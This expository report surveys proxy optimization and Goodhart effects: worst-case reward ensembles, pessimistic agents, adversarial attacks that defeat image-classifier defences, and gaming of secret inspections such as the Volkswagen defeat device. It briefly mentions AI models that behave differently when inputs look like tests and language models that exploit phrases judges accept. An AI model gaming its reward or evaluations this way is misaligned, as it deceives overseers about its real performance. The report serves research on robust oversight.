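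To do better, they assume that the robot doesn't waste resources and lowers an unlisted attribute only to improve a listed one. A person who can see every attribute and changes the proxy often enough can then keep improving the outcome as long as some attributes matter more at the margin than others. In the four-attribute example, this person would add the fourth attribute to the proxy once it became scarce. The improvement depends on somebody noticing the scarcity in time to revise the proxy.

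### Comparing with a safe baseline

A baseline policy that people already accept can make worst-case scoring less arbitrary. Without one, arbitrary offsets can distort the result, just as they can distort an ensemble's minimum. If the true goal is added to the set in the four-attribute example with all its scores raised by 5, the rule cuts the fourth attribute to 0.0067 and the true value to −1.39.

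Comparing every policy with a baseline π₀ removes this problem. The rule becomes to maximize

min over i of [J_i(π) − J_i(π₀)].

Any constant added to a goal's scores cancels out. The baseline scores zero under every goal, so the chosen policy scores at least zero. If the true goal is in the set, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline. In the example, the rule keeps the even split when the even split is the baseline and the true goal is in the set.

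Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points in Lavaland: the robot's starting position, its typical experience in training, and a kind of average over all possible routes. Typical training experience worked best. They think this is because the test maps resembled the training maps. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

A baseline can't make up for a true goal that is missing from the set. Cutting the fourth attribute from 2.5 to 0.01 is a loss of 4.66, but it scores as an improvement of 0.86 with the original three proxies.

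Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter use of the starting point, in which the robot must leave every unlisted attribute exactly as it was. A suitable proxy then equals the true value on every outcome the robot can reach, so optimizing harder does no harm. In the example, the robot would leave the fourth attribute at 2.5 and divide the other 7.5. But the robot would have to hold constant many things that nobody has listed, which the researchers expect to remain difficult.

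*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. This definition is much more practical than requiring that a proxy never misrank two policies, but a correlation measured on ordinary driving may not hold for very unusual driving.

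A short calculation shows how quickly the protection can fade. Suppose that both rewards have a standard deviation of one under the base policy and a correlation of r. If a new policy raises the average proxy reward by g, the average true reward rises by at least

r·g − √(1 − r²)·√D.

D is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared ratio of new to old probabilities under the base policy, minus one. With r = 0.9 and g = 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.46 when D = 1, but it could fall by 0.41 when D = 9. Even with a very good proxy, improvement is guaranteed only if the system stays close enough to the baseline.

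### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent that is cautious about anything new and can ask a mentor to act for it. The mentor may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent considers many *world-models*, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that will follow its actions. At each step it does roughly the following:

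1. It updates the probability of each world-model and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a chosen share β of the total, such as 95%.
2. It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward over these models is highest.
3. It asks the mentor to act if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

The agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. More surprisingly, for a very broad class of events, an agent with β close enough to one will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. Nobody has to describe the event or even think of it in advance.

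In the proof, the agent's collection includes a world-model for each such event that matches reality until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Observations before the event fit this model and the true model equally well, so their relative probability stays constant until then. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the model in its set. Any action that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

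This addresses the problem of a forgotten goal directly. The agent avoids an unprecedented disaster even if its real rewards would ignore the disaster, because it can't rule out that they would stop. The price is a very high level of pessimism. The chance of failure is at most

(1 − β) / (c·w),

where w is the initial probability of the true world-model and c is the initial probability of the zero-reward model divided by w. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, keeping this limit at 1% requires β to be within 10⁻¹¹ of one. Cohen and Hutter suggest that many steps led by the mentor could first make w much larger in practice.

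The guarantee assumes that the possibilities the agent considers include the true world and the mentor's policy, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. It protects against a disaster only if the mentor wouldn't cause that disaster. The agent also generally requires an impractical amount of computation.

Gradual change is harder to prevent. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads pays more. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads noticeably more than half the time. An observer will eventually become 99% sure that the choices are biased, which would probably never happen if the mentor made them all. A very pessimistic agent is unlikely to make the choice that brings the observer to 99%, so one of the mentor's fair flips usually does. A slow decline in a neglected attribute could perhaps happen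 similarly, with the agent doing most of the damage and the mentor taking the final step.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses a related search for cautious but plausible hypotheses to check individual actions. It calculates an upper limit on the probability that an action will violate a safety specification, so a guardrail can reject dangerous actions. This avoids planning for the worst case in everything, but somebody has to write the specification, and it may leave out the same things as the proxy.

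### Worlds outside the model

No real agent is likely to have an exact model of the world, which contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complicated. Standard Bayesian learning can go badly wrong when the truth is missing from its hypotheses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives the example of a coin that lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. A learner who assumes independent flips with a fixed bias never finds the pattern. At the end of each run, it assigns a probability of about two thirds to the side that won't appear at all in the next run.

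*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) presents a framework for such cases. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis might state that every even-numbered coin flip lands heads and leave the other flips unspecified. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. The true world must satisfy one of these partial descriptions, but it doesn't have to match a complete model.

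Gelb illustrates the benefit with a bet on one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1, so the bet looks slightly favourable. But a powerful predictor chooses the question, and picks one the bettor will get wrong whenever it can. The bettor wins only when right about both questions, and so loses about 48 cents per bet on average. An infra-Bayesian agent considers every way the predictor might choose and refuses to bet. This works because refusing is a perfectly safe baseline that is certain to lose nothing.

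In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind and measured how much reward it lost by being cautious. The agent repeatedly chose between two options, one of which gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the better-looking option also occasionally caused a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and instead planned for the worst case. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents that started with either correct or badly wrong odds of being in a risky world. The table gives the median regret, which is the expected loss compared with the best policy for the actual world.

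| Share of worlds that are risky | Infra-Bayesian | Bayesian, correct odds | Bayesian, wrong odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | not reported |

Caution prevented a very large loss when the Bayesian agent was badly mistaken, and made no difference when that agent had the right odds. But it led to high regret in mostly safe worlds. Each choice of the worse option there adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent typically chose it 99 times.

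The experiment doesn't test what happens when the truth is missing, because the agent's set included both safe and risky worlds. It also covers only simple repeated choices. The theory is still at an early stage. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that the general guarantees provable so far are "pretty weak", but that the framework plausibly brings stronger ones closer.

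Even a much stronger infra-Bayesian guarantee would not solve the problem of a missing goal. The agent is uncertain about how the world works, but it scores every possible world with the same reward function. If that function ignores the fourth attribute, the agent can secure the best worst-case reward across the worlds it considers and still reduce that attribute to nothing.

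## The record of ensemble defences in image recognition

Image recognition has the longest record of ensembles facing deliberate, well-informed optimization. An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although people still see what it shows. For example, the classifier may label a photo of a dog as a car, even though the photo looks unchanged to a person. The classifier's answer is a proxy for what a person would see, and the attacker is an optimizer who searches for images where the two differ. Ordinary tests show only that the classifier and people agree on most images.

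### Static and adaptive attackers

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, distinguish a *static* attacker, who uses existing methods and doesn't know that a defence is in place, from an *adaptive* attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to beat it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that an adaptive attack must come after the defence is final, and that the test has to start again if the defenders then change anything.

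Surviving a static attack is weak evidence that a defence is robust, because existing attacks were tuned against existing defences and may work badly against a new one for reasons a competent attacker could fix. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that attacks very often fail only because people applied them wrongly. Any number of failed attacks may therefore mean only that nobody has searched well enough for the one that would prove the defence weak.

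### Three combined defences

Warren He and colleagues asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They used 100 test images each from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos in ten categories, leaving out any that the classifier already got wrong. They measured how much an attack changed an image by its *distortion*, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1). On MNIST, a distortion of 1.38 is equivalent to changing all 784 pixels by about 5% of the brightness range.

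The first defence, feature squeezing, runs a classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer shades and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. Reducing the shades removes small alterations to many pixels and smoothing removes large alterations to a few, so the two methods complement each other. The inventors of feature squeezing reported 99.74% accuracy in telling altered images from unaltered ones against static attackers.

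Reducing MNIST images to pure black and white raised the average distortion needed to fool the classifier from 1.38 to 3.86, but the adaptive attack still succeeded on every image. Smoothing alone made almost no difference. Combining the two defences raised the distortion needed to 4.76, only 23% more than reducing the images to black and white alone, and the attack again succeeded on every image. A distortion of 4.76 is equivalent to changing every pixel by 17% of the range from black to white, which people might well notice, though He and colleagues considered it very small.

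The second defence used 21 classifiers for MNIST, one trained on all ten digits and the others on subsets of them. The attack made all the relevant classifiers output the same wrong digit, chosen in advance. The third defence combined three detectors from unrelated research groups and rejected an image if any of them flagged it, which is as cautious as taking the minimum score from several reward models.

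| Defence | Distortion with no defence | With the strongest part | With the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| 21 classifiers, MNIST | 1.38 | not reported | 2.50 |
| Three detectors, CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | slightly below 0.18 | 0.18 |

In the second row, the combination looks weaker than one of its parts, probably because the search didn't find the smallest possible change. An image that gets past the combination should nearly always fool the colour-reduced classifier too, so its figure of 0.945 is probably too high. Another search in the same paper needed a distortion of 7.49 to beat the black-and-white defence, although that defence can be beaten at 3.86. All such figures are upper limits on how strong a defence is.

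### Why the parts fail together

He et al. suggest that the detectors in an ensemble share weaknesses. They built images to evade one of three detectors and tested them on the other two. One detector missed 96% of the images built against the second and 92% of those built against the third, so it added almost nothing to the ensemble. Images built against that detector fooled the others only about a fifth of the time. The detectors therefore had some independence, but an attacker can target all of them at once by looking for changes that fool every one. Correlated errors among judges create the same difficulty, except that here the attacker is deliberately searching for the shared errors.

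Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, studied a larger ensemble, with each member trained on images transformed in a different way. Among members trained on flipped, shifted or rotated images, a change designed to fool one member fooled another about 60% of the time. Attacking just one member cut the whole ensemble's accuracy to about 33%. Accuracy held up better, at around 50%, with members trained on images that had lost information, for example through compression. Adding more of these members made little difference.

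Voting can even make a classifier less accurate. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) compared one run of a classifier containing random noise with a vote over 50 runs. The vote was about 8 percentage points more accurate under weak attacks, but less accurate under strong ones. According to the paper, a strong attack fools most of the runs, so the vote is reliably wrong, while a single run is still occasionally right.

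There is also some evidence in favour of ensembles. *Multi-attacks* (2023) searched for a single alteration that would change the labels of many images at once. In tests with up to ten independently trained classifiers, one alteration could attack fewer images as the ensemble grew. But each search stopped after 500 steps, so the experiment shows that larger ensembles take more computation to attack, and doesn't show what a longer search would achieve.

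*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures shared weakness in a group of models by counting how many different alterations of an input it takes to fool a given fraction of them. A group of digit classifiers with varied designs and training needed more alterations than a group that differed only in their random starting values. When 20 varied classifiers were trained further on labels from a single teacher model, the number of alterations needed to fool 85% of them fell substantially, although each classifier was individually about as hard to fool as before. The paper also estimates that groups of language models trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus share more weaknesses than the models they started from. Testing each model separately would miss this change, which matters to anyone building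 a panel of judges from models with a common teacher.

### Later defences and their tests

The same pattern continued for years. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that seven of nine defences accepted at one major conference in 2018 relied on *obfuscated gradients*. A gradient shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output, and most attacks use it to search for adversarial examples. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing any adversarial examples, and so look strong until someone finds another way to search for them.

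In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen more defences from leading conferences. Developers knew by then that they had to test against adaptive attackers, and most of the thirteen had come with such tests. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) concludes that people should design each attack by hand for the defence it targets. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that automates part of this work by tailoring its attacks to each defence. For ten of the 24 defences tested, it found between 3% and 51% more adversarial examples than the standard set of attacks.

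Randomized ensembles have fared no better. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) examined ensembles that pick one member at random for each image. Earlier tests had shown a gain of around 15 percentage points over a single well-defended model. Those tests were adaptive because they attacked the average of the members, but in the simple case that Dbouk and Shanbhag analysed, this amounted to attacking a classifier that wasn't in the ensemble. When they attacked the members one by one, the ensemble did worse than the single model.

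Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, set out to build what they called an "anti-Goodhart ensemble". They gave a classifier several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions and took predictions from many of its internal layers. They removed arbitrary offsets from the scores, which can also spoil the minimum of several reward models. For each category they used a score such as the third highest, so that one overconfident layer couldn't determine the result. Under a standard set of attacks, the defence correctly classified about 72% of images in CIFAR-10 and 48% in CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. When they optimized images against the classifier, the results looked to people like the intended category, which suggested that the classifier had learned something close to human vision.

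In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained the defence with the published code and designed attacks for it. They tested 100 images from each collection and limited the attacks to changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of the range.

| Share of images classified correctly | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
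|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89% | 64% |
| Standard set of attacks | 62% | 48% |
| Adaptive attacks | 11% | 14% |

The rule for combining scores had mainly made the gradient hard to follow. When the researchers attacked a version that took the plain mean of the scores instead, many of the resulting images also fooled the original defence. They used only known techniques, and they comment that breaking a defence now mostly requires applying such techniques thoroughly.

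An earlier version of the evaluation put the defence's accuracy near zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the evaluation's code had mistakenly allowed changes up to 20 times larger than the limit. The table gives the corrected figures. Fort's own preliminary test of a stronger version left more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. He also showed a lecture audience two successfully attacked images with a short list of possible labels. Like the classifier, most people took a house for a road and a sea for a mountain. Such cases are hard to count as the classifier's errors, so the corrected figures may slightly understate its robustness. But two images are too few to show how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found other altered images that didn't look like the wrong category.

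The accuracy of an ensemble defence can depend heavily on what the attacker knows. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, June 2026) describes a defence that classifies each image together with four randomly altered copies, drops the version that agrees least with the rest and combines the others. On pictures of paintings, accuracy was about 73% under two kinds of attack prepared on a different model. Against an attacker who knew about the random copies, it fell to 6% or 7%, compared with 1% or 2% for a system without the defence. Taking a plain mean of the versions gave nearly the same result under this attack, so the more careful way of combining them didn't help.

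### What has lasted

Among defences without a mathematical guarantee, adversarial training has held up best. Developers attack a model during training, add the altered images to the training data with their correct labels, and repeat until the model resists the attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* lists several drawbacks. The method takes a lot of computation for large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and doesn't carry over to other kinds of change. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a test of 16 models on nine types of attack. Each model's accuracy on its worst type was below random guessing, even where average accuracy had improved.

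Adversarial training is far from a solution, even against the kind of attack it trains models to resist. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's comparisons imply that in 2024, eleven years after researchers first described adversarial examples, the best models correctly classified roughly 73% of attacked images on CIFAR-10 and a little over 40% on CIFAR-100. These attacks changed each pixel value by at most 3%.

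The other approach that has lasted is *certification*, which proves that no small change can alter the answer. One form, randomized smoothing, is itself an ensemble. It works as follows:

1. Add random, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, and let the classifier vote on them. Let p be the share of votes for the winning answer.
2. Altering the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Whatever direction the attacker chooses, the winner's share stays at or above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z.
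3. The winner keeps more than half the votes, and so still wins, as long as d is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and 99% of the votes, the answer can't change within a distance of 0.58, measured the same way He and colleagues measured distortion. The proof doesn't depend on how skilled the attacker is or how long the search takes, so the protection within that distance is lasting.

The guaranteed distance is short, however. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a distortion of 1.74, three times that distance. Extending the guarantee also takes a lot of computation, because the defender has to estimate p from a finite number of votes. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99.3%, which gives a distance of about 2.5σ. Reaching 4σ would take about 220,000 copies that all agree. Using stronger noise extends the distance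 too, but makes the images harder to recognize.

The certificate also guarantees only that small changes to the image won't change the classifier's answer, which may have been wrong to begin with. It doesn't cover larger changes, even ones that people wouldn't notice. The protection requires both a score that changes slowly and a limit on how much the attacker can change the image.

### How far the analogy holds

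The record gives good reason to judge a proxy only against an optimizer that adapts to it. Measuring a reward model's accuracy on ordinary test data is like testing a classifier on unaltered photos. Training a language model against the ensemble, as Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. did, is a much better test, but it may still be too easy. A training run keeps its method and settings even when it isn't working, whereas a person whose attack fails looks for the reason and tries something else. The randomized ensembles looked strong even under attacks aimed at them, because the search was poorly suited to the target. If the gold score doesn't fall in an experiment with an ensemble, the ensemble may be sound, or the optimizer may have failed to find its flaws.

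One reason to expect less trouble with reward models is that image attackers usually have the gradient, while best-of-n and reinforcement learning normally use only the scores and need many more trials to find the same weakness. For example, ordinary training would rarely find the high-scoring string that Kwa and colleagues' attack found. But lacking gradients is only a partial obstacle. In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) included six gradient-free attacks in their tests of systems that detect malware, spam and network intrusions, and concluded that ensembles were not reliably harder to fool than single models.

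Attackers also often know exactly how a defence works, and Koziak and Guo's results show how much that knowledge can help them. A language model in training starts without a description of the ensemble but receives a great many scores from it, so it falls somewhere between an attacker who knows nothing about the defence and one who knows how it works.

The third difference is that an attacker gains only from the classifier's mistakes, while a language model can also raise its score by giving better answers. Early in training, this may be the easiest way to raise it. That fits the initial rise in the gold score, which has no counterpart in attacks on images.

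In other ways, image attacks may understate the problem. Nearly all of these defences failed against changes of a few per cent per pixel, while a language model can write any text. A KL penalty limits how far its answers move on average, but doesn't keep each answer close to an original that people know to be good. Image attackers also usually have to find a new alteration for each picture, whereas a language model that finds a phrase most judges accept, as in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, can use it on every question.

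## Secret and random inspection of people and firms

Attackers do much better against an image classifier when they know how its defence works, so keeping a measure secret should protect it. Jeremy Bentham applied the same idea to exams in 1830, arguing that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they could not know which part the examiners would test.

An inspector or examiner can hide four different things:

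- *what* they measure, such as the questions in an exam
- *when* they measure it, such as the date of an inspection
- *the weights*, or how much each part of the score counts
- *whether* they are measuring at all, as when a mystery shopper poses as an ordinary customer

Hiding one fact about an inspection does not hide the others. A surprise inspection hides the date, for example, but the shopkeeper still sees the inspector walk in.

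### When uncertainty spreads effort and when people give up

Suppose an exam has room for only two of a course's ten topics, and a student earns 50 points for each tested topic they know. Learning a topic takes effort, which we can also count in points. If the teacher announces the two topics before the students study, learning either one is worth 50 points and learning any other is worth nothing. If the teacher draws them at random after the students have studied, each topic has a one in five chance of appearing, so learning any topic is worth 10 points on average.

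| Student's cost of learning a topic | Topics learned if announced | Topics learned if secret |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 2 | 10 |
| 20 points | 2 | 0 |

Keeping a test's contents secret works very well for quick learners but makes slow learners give up. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, concluded that incentives should be concentrated for people who find the desired action difficult. For slow learners, this means announcing exactly what the test requires.

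Higher stakes can get the slow student to study again. If the topics are secret and each tested topic earns 150 points, learning any topic is worth 30 points on average, and both students learn all ten. If the topics are announced, higher stakes change nothing here, because both students still learn only two. Secrecy makes a small test work like a broad one, but only for topics that might come up. Students still gain no points by learning a topic the examiners would never ask about, just as worst-case scoring doesn't protect an attribute that every proxy omits.

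Police face a similar threshold. Suppose speeding is worth $30 to a driver, the fine is $100 and patrols catch 20% of speeders. The expected fine is $20, so the driver speeds every day. If the police concentrate all their patrols on half the days, and drivers know when a crackdown is on, the expected fine on those days is $40 and the driver slows down. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that such crackdowns can be part of the best strategy for minimizing crime.

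### Hidden weights and the dislike of risk

Random weights work differently. Suppose a worker divides ten hours between two tasks, and the employer then tosses a coin to choose one task and pays $10 for each hour spent on it. Spending all ten hours on one task pays either $100 or nothing, while spending five on each pays $50 for certain, so the average is $50 either way. A worker who dislikes risk will split the time, but one who cares only about the average will do whichever task is easier.

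Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, developed this into a full model. The employer wants work on both tasks, but only the worker knows which one is easier. Each unit of work on the harder task takes λ times as much effort. A coin toss decides which task pays β per unit and which pays only k·β, where k is less than one. If the worker does some of each task, the amounts of work differ by

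log((λ − k)/(1 − k·λ)) / (r·β·(1 − k)),

where r measures how much the worker dislikes risk.

For example, let λ = 1.2, β = 1 and k = 0, so that only one task pays. A worker with r below about 0.4 does only the easier task. With r = 1, the worker does 0.31 units of the easier task and 0.12 of the harder one. With r = 4, the amounts are nearly equal, at 0.23 and 0.19.

The formula also shows that raising β makes the work more balanced, whereas in the usual Goodhart pattern, stronger incentives lead people to neglect whatever is rewarded less.

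Known pay rates can't achieve this balance in the model. To get work on both tasks, the employer would have to pay λ times as much for the harder one, but it doesn't know which one is harder. Offering a choice of two contracts doesn't help, because a worker would pick the one that pays extra for the task they find easy and do only that task.

Workers who dislike risk need higher pay to accept an opaque scheme. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent scheme is better if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker dislikes risk too little to do both tasks, or if the employer cares too little about balance between the tasks. They compare only simple schemes, in which final pay rises in a straight line with each score. They acknowledge that a complicated transparent scheme could do better, but people might not understand it.

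The result carries over poorly to AI training. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the average score, so a system trained this way resembles the worker who doesn't mind risk. Randomizing the weights therefore gives it the same incentives as fixing them at their average.

### Fish inspectors in Chile

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish breed. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a 2015 trial in which the national fisheries service let researchers randomize how it enforced the ban. The trial covered 106 groups of vendors, each of which moves between several street markets during the week. The researchers assigned 83 groups to be inspected and left the other 23 uninspected. Inspectors visited some of the 83 groups on a regular timetable and others on an irregular one, and visited some once a week and others twice. A vendor caught selling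 hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

The researchers sent mystery shoppers to the stalls about 900 times to find out what vendors were really doing. The shoppers asked for hake even when none was on display. Their reports never led to a fine, so vendors had little reason to learn to spot the shoppers.

The table shows how inspections changed the share of stalls selling any hake, compared with markets that had no intervention.

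| Type of visit | Change in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Regular timetable | −6.0 | 8.3 |
| Irregular timetable | −19.2 | 9.4 |
| Twice a week | −7.0 | 9.5 |
| Once a week | −16.2 | 9.0 |

The advantage of irregular visits is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036). Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also conclude that more frequent visits backfired, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28).

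Vendors adapted in two ways. When inspections followed a regular timetable, they moved their hake sales to markets and weekdays that the inspectors didn't visit. The evidence for this is weaker, because the fisheries service chose which of a group's markets to visit. Vendors also learned what inspectors overlooked. Some kept hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put fresh hake on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban, and inspectors often let this claim pass. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in the inspected markets used one of these tricks. The shoppers found neither trick in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected one.

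Looking only at the displays would have overstated the policy's effect. Inspections alone reduced open sales of fresh hake by 17.8 points but reduced all hake sales by only 13.0 points, which is not clearly different from zero.

In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, each visit makes the vendor expect more visits but also teaches the vendor how to avoid a fine. Suppose that selling hake earns $30 a day, that hiding it costs $5, and that inspectors come one day in five:

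1. A vendor who sells openly expects to pay $40 a day in fines, and so stops selling.
2. After several visits, the vendor finds a hiding place that works 60% of the time. The expected fine drops to $16, and selling pays again.
3. If inspectors come twice as often, the vendor learns faster. Once the hiding place works 85% of the time, the expected fine is only $12, despite the extra visits.

In the researchers' simulations, this disadvantage of frequent visits is temporary. Once vendors have little left to learn, more visits deter more sales. The trial lasted only a month, so it can't show whether this happens in practice.

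Irregular timing stops vendors from working around the timetable, but in the model they learn to hide fish just as quickly. To stop that, inspectors would have to change what they look for.

The trial also tested letters, flyers and posters asking people not to buy hake in September. On its own, this campaign reduced hake sales by 13.1 points, about as much as inspections did, and vendors exposed only to the campaign didn't hide or "freeze" any fish. With fewer willing customers, selling hake was less profitable even for vendors who could hide it well. The Chilean government later chose to expand the campaign.

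### Air monitors with a public calendar

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the amount of fine particles in the air, and counties that exceed the limits face costly restrictions. To save money, many monitoring sites measure particles only one day in six. The EPA publishes the dates before the year begins.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 of these sites. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days on average. The gap was over 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap when the level had been far below the limit.

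Several checks suggest that the calendar caused the gap. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around sites that followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When 490 of the one-day-in-six sites closed, the gap around them disappeared.

The gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days disappeared because pollution rose on the days that had previously been monitored and barely changed on the others. The gaming had therefore made the official record look too good, apparently without making the air any worse than it would have been with no monitor.

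Local governments probably played a part. They can ask people to drive less and save energy by issuing public warnings, and they were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. But the increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so it explains little of the gap by itself.

More frequent measurement helped here. Around sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not clearly different from zero. The contrast with Chile makes sense. Cities exploited the days without measurement, and measuring every day leaves none. The Chilean fish vendors also exploited the inspectors' habits, and extra visits gave them more chances to learn those habits.

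Choosing monitoring days at random would also make them harder to exploit, but Zou identifies two difficulties. Staff have to collect filters and analyse them in a laboratory, which is hard to organize at short notice. If the EPA instead drew the dates in advance and told only local governments, polluters might still find out. Daily measurement avoids both problems, but the EPA estimated in 1993 that it cost about $41,000 per site each year, compared with $21,000 for measuring one day in six.

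Secret inspection dates also help little if the inspected party controls the instrument. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether local governments' air quality monitors tended to shut down on days when those governments had forecast bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, it found clusters of monitors with suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas.

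### Cars that recognized the test

Random test dates would not have stopped Volkswagen from cheating on emissions tests. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software in certain diesel cars that detected a test and turned the full emissions controls on only while it lasted. The cars met the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

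Volkswagen's deception went on for years. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* lists cars from model years 2009 to 2015. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, reports that the deception involved nearly half a million vehicles.

Measuring cars in ordinary use led to the discovery. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that a 2014 independent analysis by researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, raised questions about the cars' emissions on the road. The two regulators then uncovered the software.

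A secret test has to look like normal use. That is fairly easy with a car, because researchers can measure its exhaust while somebody drives it. It is harder when the test has to include rare or dangerous situations. Some AI models also behave differently when their input looks like a test.

In all three cases, gaming came to light when somebody compared the official measure with one that the vendors, cities or carmaker had not prepared for. The mystery shoppers, the satellite and the road measurements were not especially precise, but nobody had yet had a reason to game them. That advantage may not last if regulators start to base penalties on such checks.

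### What secrecy costs honest people

A hidden measure gives people less guidance. Manheim points out that it motivates them only if they already understand the goal, since otherwise the rewards seem arbitrary. An experienced teacher may know what good teaching involves without seeing the inspector's checklist, but a new teacher may need the checklist to improve.

Secrecy also makes the people who run the system less accountable. The *U.S. News* law school rankings illustrate the trade-off. Ederer and colleagues describe how the magazine disclosed its weights, which were 40% for reputation, 25% for selectivity, 20% for graduates' job placement and 15% for faculty resources. Some schools responded by admitting fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, or by creating jobs for their own graduates. Hiding the weights would have made these tricks less certain to work, but it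 would also have prevented applicants from judging whether the ranking reflected what they cared about, and schools from checking it for mistakes or favouritism.

As a compromise, Manheim suggests settling part of the measure after the work is done. An employer might announce ten possible measures, then choose the weights at the end of the year and discard any measure that people have gamed. The risk that a gamed measure will count for nothing deters gaming. However, a manager could use this freedom to reward friends or justify a decision already made, and employees would wait longer for feedback. To limit favouritism, Manheim proposes giving the choice to somebody with no direct stake in it, or committing in advance to a random draw. The rules of the draw can be public, with only the result hidden until the end. But random weights match the true goal less closely than well-chosen ones.

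Random measures also make scores noisier and pay riskier. In the exam on two of ten topics, a student who knows exactly five has a 22% chance of full marks and a 22% chance of zero. If the scores for two tasks have independent errors, paying for both lets the errors partly cancel out. In Ederer and colleagues' model, paying for only one task, chosen at random, at least doubles the cost of the risk from these errors for the same total effort.

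More exams would even out the luck, but each one would also show students more of what the examiners like to ask.

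## How repeated scoring reveals a hidden measure

Every score calculated from a hidden measure reveals a little about it. This *leakage* adds up, so an optimizer that sees only its own scores can eventually work out what the measure rewards.

### Recovering an answer key from scores

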